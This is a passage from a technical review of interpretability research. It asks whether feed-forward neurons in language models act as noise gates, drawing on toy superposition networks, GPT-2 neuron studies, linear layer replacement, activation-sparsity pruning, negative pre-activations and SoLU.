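With n neurons, a network can store a number of features exponential in n but can compute at most about n²/log n. Storage takes so few neurons because it leaves all the interference to be handled elsewhere.

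### What small trained networks learn

These constructions show what weights could do, but training might find something else. In 2025 Braun and colleagues published a toy network that seemed to compute in superposition. It had 50 ReLU neurons and was trained to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. A network that handled 50 inputs perfectly and ignored the rest would have an average squared error of 0.083, and theirs reached about 0.06.

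In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025) traced the advantage to an accident in the set-up. The network's residual connection passed the inputs through random, slightly overlapping directions, which mixed a little of every input into the targets of the others. The neurons had learned to correct for this mixing. When the amount of mixing was small, increasing it lowered the loss almost in proportion. When they moved a trained network to targets without the mixing, the loss immediately rose to 0.083 or above.

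Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the mixing and changed the loss. Under squared error, a network gains little by sharing neurons between features, because an error of 1 on one feature and 0 on another gives the same loss as an error of 0.71 on both. If the loss is the fourth power of the error, spreading the error over both features by sharing neurons halves the loss. Their network again learned 50 features and ignored 50 when trained on squared error, but it learned all 100 about equally well when trained on the fourth power. Its fourth-power loss was then 28 times lower than that of a network that handles only half the features. Every exponent they tried above 2, starting with 2.5, had the same effect.

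The trained network gives each feature a codeword of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. An active feature sends a large positive input (a weight of about 0.34) to the neurons in its codeword and a slightly negative one (−0.02) to the others, which the ReLU sets to zero. The output weights then decode the codeword. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim confirmed this by moving one feature's activations onto another's neurons, which switched the output to the second feature every time.

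This resembles Hänni and colleagues' random codes but has little of their error correction. Codewords overlap, so an active feature still leaks into the outputs of others. The network reduces this leak by making all its outputs smaller than they should be, which also reduces the signal. Its neurons have no biases, so they cannot set a threshold that separates the signal from the leak. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim leave open whether error-correction layers appear in deeper networks.

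Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a network on the pairwise AND task with 100 inputs, three of them active, and 1,000 neurons for 4,950 pairs. Each neuron had to serve many pairs, though the inputs were not in superposition. Training produced dense connections, unlike the sparse ones in the theoretical designs. Every neuron is connected to every input with a weight of either about 0.1 or about −0.25, seemingly at random. For any pair of inputs, the neurons fall into four groups according to their two weights. The summed output of the groups with equal weights, minus that of the groups with unequal weights, is close to zero unless both inputs are active. The other inputs add noise to each neuron. The ReLU is essential for computing the AND, but the readout removes most of this noise by averaging over hundreds of neurons.

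In January 2026, Dmitry Vaintrob, who co-wrote Hänni's paper, trained a network only to remove noise. The input is a list of 3,072 numbers, all zero except for two or three ones, with a little random noise added to every entry. The network has to return the list without the noise, using a hidden layer of only 1,024 neurons. Plain squared error fails here too, because a list of zeros is wrong in only two or three entries, so Vaintrob gave the ones more weight in the loss.

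Most of the trained input weights were close to zero, and the rest clustered around a single size of about 1.5. Which neuron read which input looked random. With more neurons than inputs, the weights took only five exact values. Vaintrob compares the case with fewer neurons to a magnet in which neighboring atoms cannot all point in opposite directions. No arrangement keeps every feature apart, and a random one is about as good as any. The result supports the theory's random codes, but it is weak evidence that networks learn to gate, because the nonlinearity Vaintrob chose to make the mathematics easier, tanh(x)³, already suppresses small values. It turns 0.1 into 0.001 and 1.5 into 0.74. When he used GELU and a different loss, the weights formed a more complicated pattern, which the theory explains only loosely.

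These networks can learn to share neurons among features, but a threshold is only one of several ways they deal with interference. The choice of loss also matters a lot. Language models train on neither squared error nor the fourth power of the error, so the toy results do not carry over directly.

### Does suppressing noise cost information?

If suppressing noise takes a lot of weight capacity, a network should do it only where it helps. *in search of natural features* uses this reasoning as the theoretical case for the amplification score. It argues that removing noise from a fixed random direction requires at least one bit of information in the weights. Suppressed noise along a direction would then be evidence that the model uses some of its capacity to preserve that signal. Finding information along a direction would not be enough, because storing information in superposition takes so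 little capacity.

Another counting argument limits how many directions a layer can clean. Suppose a layer of a given size can remove noise from any N independent directions. A layer of that size could then also clean any subset of them and send the others to zero. There are 2^N subsets, and each requires different weights. A layer with about d² weights of b bits each has at most 2^(bd²) settings, so N can be no larger than bd². Adler and Shavit's construction shows that, for sparse enough features, this bound is tight up to logarithmic factors.

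The counting is correct, but it doesn't fully support the conclusion, partly because it covers only directions chosen before looking at the weights. Gating a special set of directions can take far fewer parameters. For example, if neuron i reads and writes only coordinate i, and all neurons share the same weights and negative bias, the layer gates all 768 coordinate axes with only three distinct parameter values. The post's assumption that the directions are random and independent excludes such cases.

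A search for the directions with the highest scores breaks that assumption, because the weights determine which directions it returns. Even a crude description of a direction in 768 dimensions that records only the sign of each coordinate takes 768 bits. The choice of direction can therefore contain far more information than the one bit that the argument includes for suppressing noise along it.

Third, information in the weights need not come from training. A layer with random weights contains at least as many bits as a trained one. Hänni and colleagues prove that a linear readout can recover the AND of any pair of features from a sufficiently wide random layer. They conclude that finding a concept with a linear probe is weak evidence that the model uses it. The same caution applies to a direction that happens to pass large signals better than small ones.

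The argument is strongest when a direction is identified independently of the layer's weights and the layer suppresses noise along it much more than along comparable random directions. Chance would then be an unlikely explanation. The minimum of one bit per direction is also too loose a bound to predict how many such directions a layer has. At 16 bits per weight, a feed-forward layer of GPT-2 small has about 75 million bits, so the bound allows thousands of times as many directions as the 20,000 features in the example.

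### Noise that a network can tolerate

Interference affects weights as well as activations. When two layers communicate through a crowded residual stream, a feature written by the first layer also reaches unrelated features in the second because their directions overlap. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call these accidental connections interference weights and describe them as essentially noise that does not lower the loss and may raise it. They trained two copies of a toy network, with 100 features in 20 dimensions, from different random starting points. The useful connections were clearly positive in both copies, while the accidental connections in one copy were unrelated to those in the other.

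*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026) found interference weights in a one-layer transformer trained on text. The model has a 256-dimensional residual stream and 2.9 million parameters, but writing out every connection between tokens, features and possible outputs gives about 331 million "virtual" weights. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" raises the probability that "utions" comes next, though "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so the connection makes the prediction worse whenever it has an effect.

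Training had not removed it, but it did little harm. When the model completes the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the direct path, the attention layer and the feed-forward layer each give their highest score to a different wrong token. All three also give a fairly high score to the correct token, "E", so it wins when the model adds the scores. Much as in Newgas's network, the signals agree while the errors differ, so no gate has to remove the errors first. Across the whole model, deleting the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats (the note's unit of loss), and deleting 85% raised it by 0.1.

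A network may therefore leave much of the interference unsuppressed, as long as something later outweighs it. This is consistent with the argument of Hänni and colleagues, which concerns noise that grows over many layers. In a one-layer model, the noise passes through at most one feed-forward layer before reaching the output, so it has little opportunity to grow.

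## Do neurons in trained language models behave like gates?

Theory and toy networks show that neurons could act as gates. The simplest way to test this in a real language model is to run ordinary text through it and see whether its neurons are mostly either on or off.

### On and off in GPT-2 small

In March 2026, Balogh ran 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text through GPT-2 small and counted a neuron as on whenever its GELU output exceeded 0.1. He also fitted the best linear map from each layer's inputs to its outputs, and measured the layer's nonlinearity on each token as the distance between the map's prediction and the real output.

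Eight neurons stand out in the last layer (layer 11, counting from 0). Neuron 2123 is on for 0.4% of the most linear quarter of tokens and for 81% of the most nonlinear twentieth. The other seven, the "consensus" neurons, are on for 75% to 99% of the linear tokens and 16% to 26% of the nonlinear ones. The layer's effect on the model's predictions varies with the number of consensus neurons that are on. The table's last column gives the rise in perplexity when Balogh deleted the layer's whole output at the tokens in each row.

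| Consensus neurons on | Share of tokens | Neuron 2123 on | Size of layer's output | Cost of deleting the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 94.7% | 194 | +43.3% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 56.5% | 126 | +31.6% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 10.3% | 89 | +19.1% |
| 6 | 29.2% | 1.4% | 76 | +14.7% |
| 7 | 25.9% | 0.5% | 70 | +10.1% |

Balogh concludes that the layer makes a binary decision about which tokens need nonlinear processing, while the strength of the activations determines how much they get. He used eight neurons (only one of them from the group above) to predict whether a token was among the most nonlinear 25%. A classifier was right 79.2% of the time with only the on/off values and 78.8% of the time with the full activations, so rounding to on or off lost no accuracy. But always answering "no" is right 75% of the time, so the eight neurons predict little in either form. The full activations were better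 for predicting the size of the layer's output, explaining 36% of the variance, against 22% for the on/off values.

The pattern is also looser than "a hard IF/ELSE", as the paper calls it. Neuron 2123 is 93% to 98% mutually exclusive with each consensus neuron, meaning that when at least one of the pair is on, both are on only 2% to 7% of the time. But neuron 2123 is on for just 11% of tokens, so these percentages would be high even if the neurons were independent. For consensus neuron 2, the figure is 95.7%, compared with 89% under independence. When neuron 2123 is on, neuron 2 is still on about a third of the time.

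The steady trend in the table is better evidence. Balogh drew 1,000 random groups of seven often-active neurons and one rarely active neuron. The steepest trend among them spanned 54 percentage points, compared with 94 for the real group. An untrained GPT-2 showed no trend, so GELU's shape alone does not produce it. The comparison favors the real neurons, though, because Balogh chose them from all 3,072 for their large differences but drew the other groups at random.

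How gate-like the neurons look depends on the output threshold for counting them as "on". An output of 0.1 corresponds to a pre-activation of about 0.18, where GELU's gate is only 57% open. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 1 lowers the consensus neurons' average firing rate from 74.5% to 23.4%, so about two thirds of their "on" outputs lie between 0.1 and 1, inside the transition region where Rossi found most pre-activations. Neuron 2123 is closer to a real switch by these figures, since its output exceeds 0.1 on 11.3% of tokens and 1 on 6.2%.

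Neuron 2123 indicates what thousands of other neurons are doing, but it does not control the layer. Setting its output to zero changes perplexity by less than 0.1%, and forcing it on has no measurable effect.

Balogh also argues for binary routing by showing that polynomials fail to fit the nonlinear part of the layer's output. On the most nonlinear tokens, the polynomials explained at most 6% of the variance in layer 9 and 26% in layer 11. This is weak evidence against a smooth function, because his fits must have left out most of the terms in a full polynomial. A full polynomial of degree 7 in the 50 variables he used has 264 million terms, far more than 100,000 tokens could determine.

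Other layers show less of the pattern. Layers 1 to 3 each have a single "gateway" neuron that tends to activate on mildly nonlinear tokens. Layers 4 to 6 have neither a gateway nor a consensus group. Partial versions of the last layer's arrangement appear in layer 0 and from layer 7 onwards.

### Naming the neurons of the last layer

A month later, in *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) returned to the last layer and assigned roles to 27 of its neurons. Each of the seven consensus neurons tracks some aspect of ordinary prose. For example, neuron 2 is active in the middle of clauses and inactive at their boundaries. Neuron 2123 belongs to a core of five neurons that activate almost together and push the prediction towards common words such as "the" and "in". Ten more neurons mainly suppress wrong candidates, and five detect boundaries such as paragraph breaks.

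Most of the layer's contribution to prediction seems to come from the roughly 3,040 neurons that Balogh could not label individually, rather than from the neurons with these roles. When neuron 2123 is strongly active, the core accounts for 54% of the output's size, yet zeroing the core raises perplexity by only 0.2%. Zeroing the ten suppressing neurons raises it by 1.3%, and zeroing all 20 labeled neurons outside the consensus group raises it by 2.1%. In the March paper, deleting the whole layer raised it by 16.9%.

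The follow-up also complicates the claim that neuron 2123 is a switch. It reports that the neuron's output exceeds 0.1 in magnitude on 70.9% of tokens, with a large cluster near 0.3, and exceeds 1 on 11.3%. GELU's output never falls below −0.17, so the cluster near 0.3 must be positive, and the March paper would have counted it as on. But the March paper gives 11.3% as the share above 0.1, so the two papers cannot both be right. If the follow-up is correct, the neuron has a weak level and a strong level and is rarely off.

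Balogh also measures when the layer helps. With none of the consensus neurons on, the layer raises the probability of the correct next token by 0.187 on average. This benefit shrinks as more of them turn on, and with five or more on, the layer lowers the average probability, by as much as 0.020 when all seven are on. He suggests skipping the layer on those tokens, but deleting it there raised perplexity by 10.1% in the March paper. A layer can lower the average probability of the correct token and still improve perplexity, because perplexity heavily penalizes cases where that probability is tiny. Even with all seven neurons on, the layer changed the model's top guess from wrong to right 7,674 times and from right to wrong 3,530 times.

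The follow-up also reports that no earlier layer has a comparable structure, which fits poorly with the March paper's findings for layers 7 to 10. Its automatic search of every layer scored each pair of neurons by how often both were on when either was. The best score outside the last layer was 0.38, compared with 0.998 in the known core. But the search scored only 0.12 in the last layer, so it missed the core there and could have missed similar groups in other layers.

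### Replacing a layer with a linear map

Replacing a feed-forward layer with a linear map removes all its gating. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, also from March 2026, did this one layer at a time in six models. For each layer, it collected inputs and outputs for 10,000 tokens and fitted a linear map Wx + b, where x is the layer's input, W is a matrix and b is a vector. The fit used least squares with a small penalty on large weights. It then replaced the layer with this map and measured perplexity on other text from the same Wikipedia corpus. This is a milder change than deleting GELU, because the fitted map includes the average effect of the gates.

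| Model (parameters) | Layers tested | Cheapest layer | Costliest layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium (345M) | 23 of 24 | +1.6% (layer 8) | +12.3% (layer 23) |
| GPT-2 Large (774M) | 36 of 36 | +0.4% (layer 5) | +3.7% (layer 31) |
| Pythia-160M | 5 of 12 | +8.6% (layer 5) | +118% (layer 2) |
| Pythia-410M | 6 of 24 | +3.1% (layer 12) | +28.6% (layer 6) |
| Pythia-1B | 6 of 16 | +7.4% (layer 6) | +31.7% (layer 2) |
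| Pythia-2.8B | 32 of 32 | +1.9% (layer 10) | +513% (layer 0) |

The sweep of GPT-2 Medium omits layer 0, which the paper describes as catastrophic to replace. In other models too, the layers whose replacement hurts performance most tend to be near the start or end of the network. In Pythia-2.8B, replacing any one of layers 7 to 15 reduces performance by less than 4%.

GPT-2 and Pythia both use GELU, so the activation function cannot explain why Pythia depends much more on its nonlinearity. The paper suggests that GPT-2's feed-forward layers receive the results of attention, while Pythia's run in parallel with attention and have to do more of the computation themselves. The two families also differ in other ways, including how they encode word order, and no experiment separated these possible causes.

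The residual stream carries the token's vector past the layer regardless, so replacing the layer with a linear map may also do little harm because the layer contributed little. The study does not compare the replacement with pruning, which would show how much of each layer's contribution the linear map preserves.

Replacing any one of layers 10 to 13 of GPT-2 Medium raised perplexity by about 2%, but replacing all four raised it by 17.9%, more than the sum of the separate increases. Replacing twelve middle layers at once raised it by 246%. This is consistent with later layers correcting the errors of earlier ones, though errors can also compound for other reasons.

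After further training on Wikipedia text, the model with four linear layers reached a perplexity 10.2% below the original, and *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* calls the replaced layers "actively harmful". The paper's control experiment is evidence against this. With a larger training budget, the linear version improved by 13.5%, less than the 14.8% for an unmodified model with the same budget. Only a version that learned to mix the linear map with the original layer did better than the unmodified model, improving by 17.3%.

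### How thousands of gates can look linear

Even ReLU, a perfectly sharp gate, is partly linear, since ReLU(z) equals the linear term z/2 plus |z|/2. If pre-activations follow a standard normal distribution, the best linear fit accounts for 73% of the variance in ReLU's output and 72% of the variance in GELU's.

Gates can also cancel each other's curvature. Suppose one neuron has a pre-activation of z, and another has the opposite input weights and the opposite output weights. Together they contribute

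GELU(z) − GELU(−z) = z

times the first neuron's output weights. This is exactly linear, because one gate opens by just as much as the other closes. A real layer need not contain exact pairs. The paper's own explanation is looser: with thousands of neurons, small departures from linearity tend to average out.

Perplexity is also an average, so it can hide gates that matter on only a few tokens. A 1% increase means the loss rose by an average of 0.01 nats per token. If replacing a gate with the linear map left the loss unchanged on 99 tokens but raised it by 1 nat on the hundredth, perplexity would rise by only 1%, even though the probability of the correct token in that one case would fall to 37% of what it was.

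GPT-2 Medium seems to fit this pattern. In layer 12, the median extra loss was 0.003 nats, but the worst 5% of tokens each had an extra loss of at least 0.45 nats. Those tokens alone would raise perplexity by about 2.3%, which is roughly the whole increase from replacing the layer. So a layer can be nearly linear on average and still have neurons that gate particular tokens. The result does rule out the idea that this layer's gates make an important difference to the prediction at every token. Nonlinearity on the remaining tokens could also come from something other than gating, such as the multiplication that GELU neurons can perform on small signals.

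Which tokens need the nonlinearity is hard to predict. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* trained a simple classifier to decide, from the layer's input, when the linear map would be enough. In GPT-2 Medium, it scored between 0.54 and 0.61, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The word itself didn't predict this either. Of the tokens that seemed to need the nonlinearity in one set of Wikipedia articles, 32% still did in another set, and for 27% the linear map was better.

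### Do larger models have the same gates?

The evidence for on/off routing comes from one model, GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. Balogh did not find the pattern clearly in GPT-2 Medium or Large, but he checked only neurons with the same numbers as in GPT-2 small. Neurons have no natural order, so neuron 2123 in GPT-2 Medium does not correspond to neuron 2123 in GPT-2 small. A proper test would search each model separately, and the follow-up predicts that such a search would find the pattern in the last layer.

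He also considers the possibility that larger models really do lack the pattern. A layer with only 3,072 neurons may have too few to do anything smoother than switch sharply. The linear replacements offer some indirect support, since no single replacement does much damage in GPT-2 Large and the median damage within the Pythia family falls as models grow. However, deeper models usually spread their work over more layers, which by itself makes each replacement less damaging. Replacing layer 0 in Pythia-2.8B also does huge damage, so a larger model can depend heavily on the nonlinearity of one layer.

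### Writing back what the neuron reads

Even a neuron that switches cleanly amplifies the direction it reads only if it is an enrichment neuron, which writes along that same direction. To favor strong signals over weak ones, it must also have a bias that places its threshold within the range of signals that actually occur, because a neuron that is always open amplifies both.

A depletion neuron can do the same job for the opposite direction. Suppose a ReLU neuron reads −u with a bias of 1 and writes +u, and the layer's constant term subtracts 1. A component x along u then becomes

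x + ReLU(1 − x) − 1 = ReLU(x − 1)

so 0.5 becomes 0 and 3 becomes 2. This is soft thresholding, and it removes the weak component from the residual stream, which an enrichment neuron cannot do. The neuron is open for weak signals along u and closes as they grow.

Most neurons in GELU models seem to write against what they read. Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, trained GELU models of 29, 124 and 405 million parameters from scratch, with three runs of each. For each neuron, they worked out which change in the residual stream would raise its output most, averaged this over sample tokens, and compared the resulting direction with the neuron's output weights. In the largest model, 83.2% of neurons wrote against that direction, up from half before training. Among the 16 most strongly coupled neurons in each layer, 98.5% did. Strong enrichment neurons, which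 write along that direction, appeared mostly in the last layers.

The pattern appeared within the first few percent of training. It did not form when Oh and colleagues shuffled the word order of the training text, so models learn it from the structure of language and not from word frequencies alone. When the researchers swapped output weights between neurons partway through training, the output weights shifted back towards matching their new input weights, which hardly changed.

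The effect also shows up in whole layers. From the fifth to the twenty-first layer of the largest model, the average Jacobian shows that a small increase in the input along most directions makes the layer write in the opposite direction. Because the Jacobian is averaged over tokens, it can't be used to tell whether this opposition is stronger for weak signals, as in a noise gate, or for strong ones, as in a limiter. Oh and colleagues leave open why training produces this arrangement.

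### Gated neurons use one direction to control another

Most current models use neurons with two sets of input weights, one for the gate value g and one for the input value u. Gerstner and Schütze sorted these neurons by whether their output weights have a cosine similarity with either set that exceeds 0.5 in absolute value. The counts below are for OLMo-7B.

| Class | Output weights point | Neurons | Share |
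|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | along the input weights, and along or against the gate weights | 260 | 0.07% |
| Conditional enrichment | along the input weights only | 122,347 | 34.7% |
| Depletion | against the input weights, and along or against the gate weights | 847 | 0.2% |
| Conditional depletion | against the input weights only | 12,483 | 3.5% |
| Proportional change | along or against the gate weights only | 23,942 | 6.8% |
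| Orthogonal output | elsewhere | 192,377 | 54.6% |

The closest match to a threshold amplifier is an enrichment neuron whose gate and input weights also point the same way. OLMo-7B has 24 of these among its 352,256 neurons. One detects and promotes the word "review" and responds most strongly to the line break after the description of an e-book.

Conditional enrichment is the most common class after orthogonal output, and it dominates the early-middle layers in all 12 models. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons write along or against at least one of the directions they read. In layers 7 to 11, half do, and more than 80% of these are conditional enrichment neurons. The last few layers lean towards depletion. The distribution varies between models. In the first layer of Yi-6B, 68% of neurons are conditional enrichment neurons, while in OLMo-1B conditional depletion peaks at 17% in layer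 9 of 16. Gerstner and Schütze report that Wes Gurnee and colleagues found the opposite order in GPT-2, with depletion mostly in earlier layers.

A conditional enrichment neuron applies the same gain to strong and weak signals along the direction of its input weights, because the gain depends only on g. If the input and output weights both have length 1 and point the same way, the local gain along that direction is 1 + SiLU(g), which is 3.86 for g = 3 and 0.72 for g = −1.28.

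The second figure also shows why a neuron's weights alone can give the wrong idea of what it does. When its gate value is slightly negative, an enrichment neuron subtracts a little of what it reads. Oh and colleagues found such a discrepancy in the first layers of OLMo-1B, whose weights suggest enrichment but whose average response to real text opposes the input. Because SiLU has small negative outputs, one depletion neuron in OLMo-7B even reinforces the word "again" when the residual stream contains a weak trace of it, whereas a noise gate would suppress that trace.

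Gated neurons can still apply a threshold to a single concept if both sets of weights partly detect it, which Gerstner and Schütze call double checking. Suppose a neuron's gate and input weights are perpendicular vectors of length 1. Each has a cosine of 0.71 with the direction halfway between them. A component of 0.57 along that direction gives g = u = 0.4 and an output of 0.10. A component ten times as large gives g = u = 4 and an output of 15.7, or 164 times as much. If the output weights match the input weights, the neuron writes part of this output back along the halfway direction, so it acts as a threshold amplifier for a direction that neither set of weights picks out alone. Gerstner and Schütze found double checking in many of the neurons they examined by hand, but they chose those neurons partly because they looked interpretable, so it is unclear how common double checking is across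 a whole model.

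## Are small activations only noise?

If a feed-forward layer works like a noise gate, setting its small activations to zero should do little harm to the model's performance. Engineers have tried this repeatedly because it saves time. When a neuron's output is zero, the computer can skip loading that neuron's column of output weights, and loading weights from memory is the main bottleneck when a model generates text for a single user.

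### How much pruning costs

In *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models*, Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues (2024) set a threshold for every vector that enters a weight matrix, in both attention and feed-forward layers, and zeroed every entry whose magnitude was below it. The perplexity of Llama-3-8B rose from 5.87 to 6.21 with 40% of entries zeroed, to 6.67 with 50% and to 9.06 with 65%.

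Neuron outputs can be pruned more heavily than that because so many are close to zero. In one experiment, *Prox* kept the largest 30% of a layer's neuron outputs by magnitude for each token and set the rest to zero. Perplexity rose by less than 3% in most of the models tested. The outputs roughly follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails. In an exact Laplace distribution, the largest 30% of values by magnitude hold 88% of the total squared size, leaving 12% for the other 70%. If all neurons had output weights of equal length at right angles to one another, deleting that 70% would change the layer's output by about 35% of its length. Models seem to tolerate errors of roughly that size.

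That experiment saves no time, because it computes every output before discarding most of them. The practical version uses a low-precision copy of the weights to estimate which outputs will be large, then computes only those exactly. The table shows the results when it drops about 70% of the outputs. Accuracy is an average over six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
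|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 71.1 | 66.4 | 11.3 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.1 | 73.3 | 8.2 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.9 | 76.1 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 70.1 | 67.2 | 7.1 | 8.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.9 | 77.5 | 7.4 | 946 |

Gemma-3-12B is the odd one out. Its perplexity rises more than a hundredfold, yet its accuracy hardly changes.

Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, measured critical sparsity, the largest share of activation values they could zero while a model kept 99% of its accuracy. It tended to rise with model size in the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, and it varied between tasks. In LLaDA-8B, a model that writes by gradually filling in masked text, critical sparsity for neuron outputs was 51% on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, and 83% on PIQA, a test of everyday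 physical reasoning. Some of the small values that can be zeroed on PIQA must therefore matter on WinoGrande, which suggests that they aren't only noise.

### A nearly closed gate is a poor guide to what can go

In the gated neurons of most current models, the output is SiLU(g)·u, where g is the gate value and u is the input value. A nearly shut gate does not reliably mark a neuron as disposable. *Prox* includes two earlier pruning methods, one that drops the neurons with the smallest SiLU(g) and one that drops those with the smallest u. At 60% of neurons dropped, average accuracy over ten models falls from 71.6 to 59.2 with the gate rule, but only to 68.6 with the input rule. The input rule also gives lower perplexity in seven of the ten models.

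Szatkowski and colleagues similarly found that, except perhaps in the largest models, zeroing small gate outputs hurt performance at least as much as zeroing small entries of the layer's input, which hasn't yet passed through the layer's nonlinearity. Tolerance to pruning therefore seems to be a general property of these models' activations, and a gate isn't needed to explain it. A small drop in performance is also only weak evidence that the deleted values were noise, since many layers can be replaced by a linear map without much harm.

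One result does favor a threshold. A pruning method can keep every value above a fixed size or keep the same number of the largest values for each token. In *Prox*, the fixed size did better in all eight comparisons, by an average of 1.8 points of accuracy. This suggests that a value's absolute size carries some information about its importance beyond its rank within its token.

### Reliable signals in the tail

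Pruning studies mostly look at single neurons or coordinates. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) instead looked at directions that stand for concepts such as "car" or "joy". They projected the vector of each text token or image patch onto a concept's direction and compared the resulting scores inside and outside the regions people had labeled with that concept.

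The scores of patches outside a concept were roughly normally distributed around zero. On the OpenSurfaces image set, even in the best layers, only about 40% of the patches inside a concept scored above the 98th percentile of those outside. The rest were hard to tell apart from the background. But most images that contained the concept had at least one patch above that percentile, so a detector could ignore the patches below it.

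Such a detector beat the alternatives on all six data sets in the main comparison. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and drops with both misses and false alarms, was 0.83 on the COCO image set. The next best method, asking the model directly, scored 0.69. On a set of texts labeled by emotion, the scores were 0.45 and 0.35. Using concept scores from below the top 5% to 10% of their range made detection worse.

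This is good evidence that an outside observer can't rely on weak signals along a concept direction. It is less clear that those signals are noise to the model. People label whole regions of text, so the word "the" in a joyful sentence is labeled joyful even though it may express no joy. The direction is also an estimate, and a poor estimate would make weak scores look noisier than they are.

The explanation that Goldberg and colleagues give for the tail is about attention and not the feed-forward layer. They consider an attention head that both looks for a concept's direction and writes along it. If token i has score sᵢ, the head changes it to

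sᵢ + λ Σ αᵢⱼ sⱼ

where λ is the strength of the head's writing and αᵢⱼ is the share of attention that token i pays to token j. That share is proportional to exp(γsᵢsⱼ), so tokens with high scores attend mostly to other tokens with high scores.

Suppose a text has 100 tokens, one with a score of 2, one with a score of 1 and 98 with a score of 0, and both λ and γ are 1. The top-scoring token puts about a third of its attention on itself, and its score rises to 2.73. The middle token's score rises only to 1.16, and the others' to 0.03. The gap between the top two tokens grows by 57%, while the gap between the middle token and the rest grows by only 13%. If this continues for many layers, attention concentrates on the most extreme tokens and the relative differences within the tail shrink again.

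The theory groups the contributions of feed-forward layers and all other attention heads into a leftover term. Goldberg and colleagues also tested the role of attention by disabling heads of this kind, which narrowed the gap between the tail and the other scores more than disabling random heads did. The gap between strong and weak signals can therefore grow without any gating by neurons. Researchers who measure only how signals change across a whole transformer block could wrongly attribute this effect to the feed-forward layer.

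### Removing negative values damages grammar

GELU and SiLU give small negative outputs for negative inputs, whereas a closed noise gate outputs nothing. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* tested whether models use these negative outputs.

The study focuses on what it calls Wasserstein neurons. To find them, the researchers ran ordinary text through a model and recorded each neuron's pre-activation for every token (the gate value g in gated models). They rescaled each neuron's values to mean zero and variance one, then computed the Wasserstein distance to the standard normal distribution, which is the average distance the values would have to move to match it. Wasserstein neurons are those with the largest distances, usually the top 1% in each layer. They tend to give very different pre-activations to similar inputs.

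Setting every negative pre-activation in these neurons to zero, with everything else unchanged, doubled the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B when applied to 2% of neurons. Qwen3 8B was more robust, and its perplexity doubled at 5%. Doing the same to randomly chosen neurons had a much smaller effect.

A rise in perplexity could mean general damage, so the study used a second control. It applied the same treatment to the neurons whose distributions were closest to normal, adding more of them until perplexity was as high as with the top 1% of Wasserstein neurons. This took about 40% of all neurons in Llama, 50% in Mistral and 20% in Qwen. The table shows how often each model gave the higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair on Targeted Syntactic Evaluation, a test of about 350,000 pairs on which guessing would score 50%.

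| Model | Unchanged | 1% Wasserstein neurons | Matched perplexity | 1% random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4% | 55.2% | 85.9% | 84.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 84.6% | 54.6% | 87.2% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 84.8% | 78.6% | 82.4% | 84.7% |

Llama and Mistral fell almost to chance. The damage was smaller on BLiMP, a broader grammar test, where Llama dropped from 81.2% to 77.5%. On eight tests of other abilities, the matched control instead did more harm to Llama, lowering accuracy by 11 points on average, compared with 4 points for the Wasserstein neurons. The contrast was less clear in Qwen, where the Wasserstein treatment did more harm than the control on four of the eight tests.

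One neuron in Pythia-1.4B suggests how a negative pre-activation can carry information. The researchers looked for pairs of tokens with similar inputs but very different pre-activations. In eight of the ten most extreme pairs, both pre-activations were negative. Many of the pairs contrasted small grammatical words, such as "for" and "the". GELU's output is much further below zero at −1 than at −3, so it preserves part of such a difference, and a later layer can still separate the two.

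The researchers also reversed the sign of the negative outputs in 2% of Llama's neurons, which raised perplexity from 6.5 to 2,277. They conclude that the sign matters as well as the size. Reversing a number changes it twice as much as zeroing it does, so some extra damage was to be expected, but probably not that much. The controls don't show whether the variation in negative outputs carries information. If a neuron's negative output is nearly the same for most tokens, deleting it removes a constant that later layers rely on, which could hurt the model even if the variation carried no information. Replacing each negative output with the neuron's average negative output would separate the effect of losing the constant from the effect of losing the variation.

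The grammar study and the pruning results can be reconciled because the two experiments removed different values. Pruning by the size of SiLU(g)·u keeps a neuron with a negative gate value if its input value is large enough, whereas setting negative gate values to zero deletes that neuron's output however large it is. This may also explain why Liu and colleagues found that models break down when ReLU replaces SiLU without retraining. The grammar study is therefore better evidence that neurons with negative gate values still pass useful signals than that those signals are small.

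### When large values suppress small ones

Researchers at Anthropic tried building the suppression of small values into the model. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced GELU with a function called SoLU:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Here x is the list of all pre-activations in a layer. The softmax takes the exponential of each one and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, so each neuron's gate depends on every other neuron.

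Suppose a layer has four neurons with pre-activations of 4, 1, 4 and 1. Their exponentials are 54.6, 2.7, 54.6 and 2.7, which sum to 114.6. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives a gate of 0.476 for each 4 and 0.024 for each 1. Multiplying each pre-activation by its gate gives outputs of about 1.9 and 0.024. The large pre-activations were 4 times the small ones, but the large outputs are about 80 times the small ones. GELU would have given 4.0 and 0.84. If all four pre-activations were 1, each output would be 0.25, about ten times the output of a 1 in the first example.

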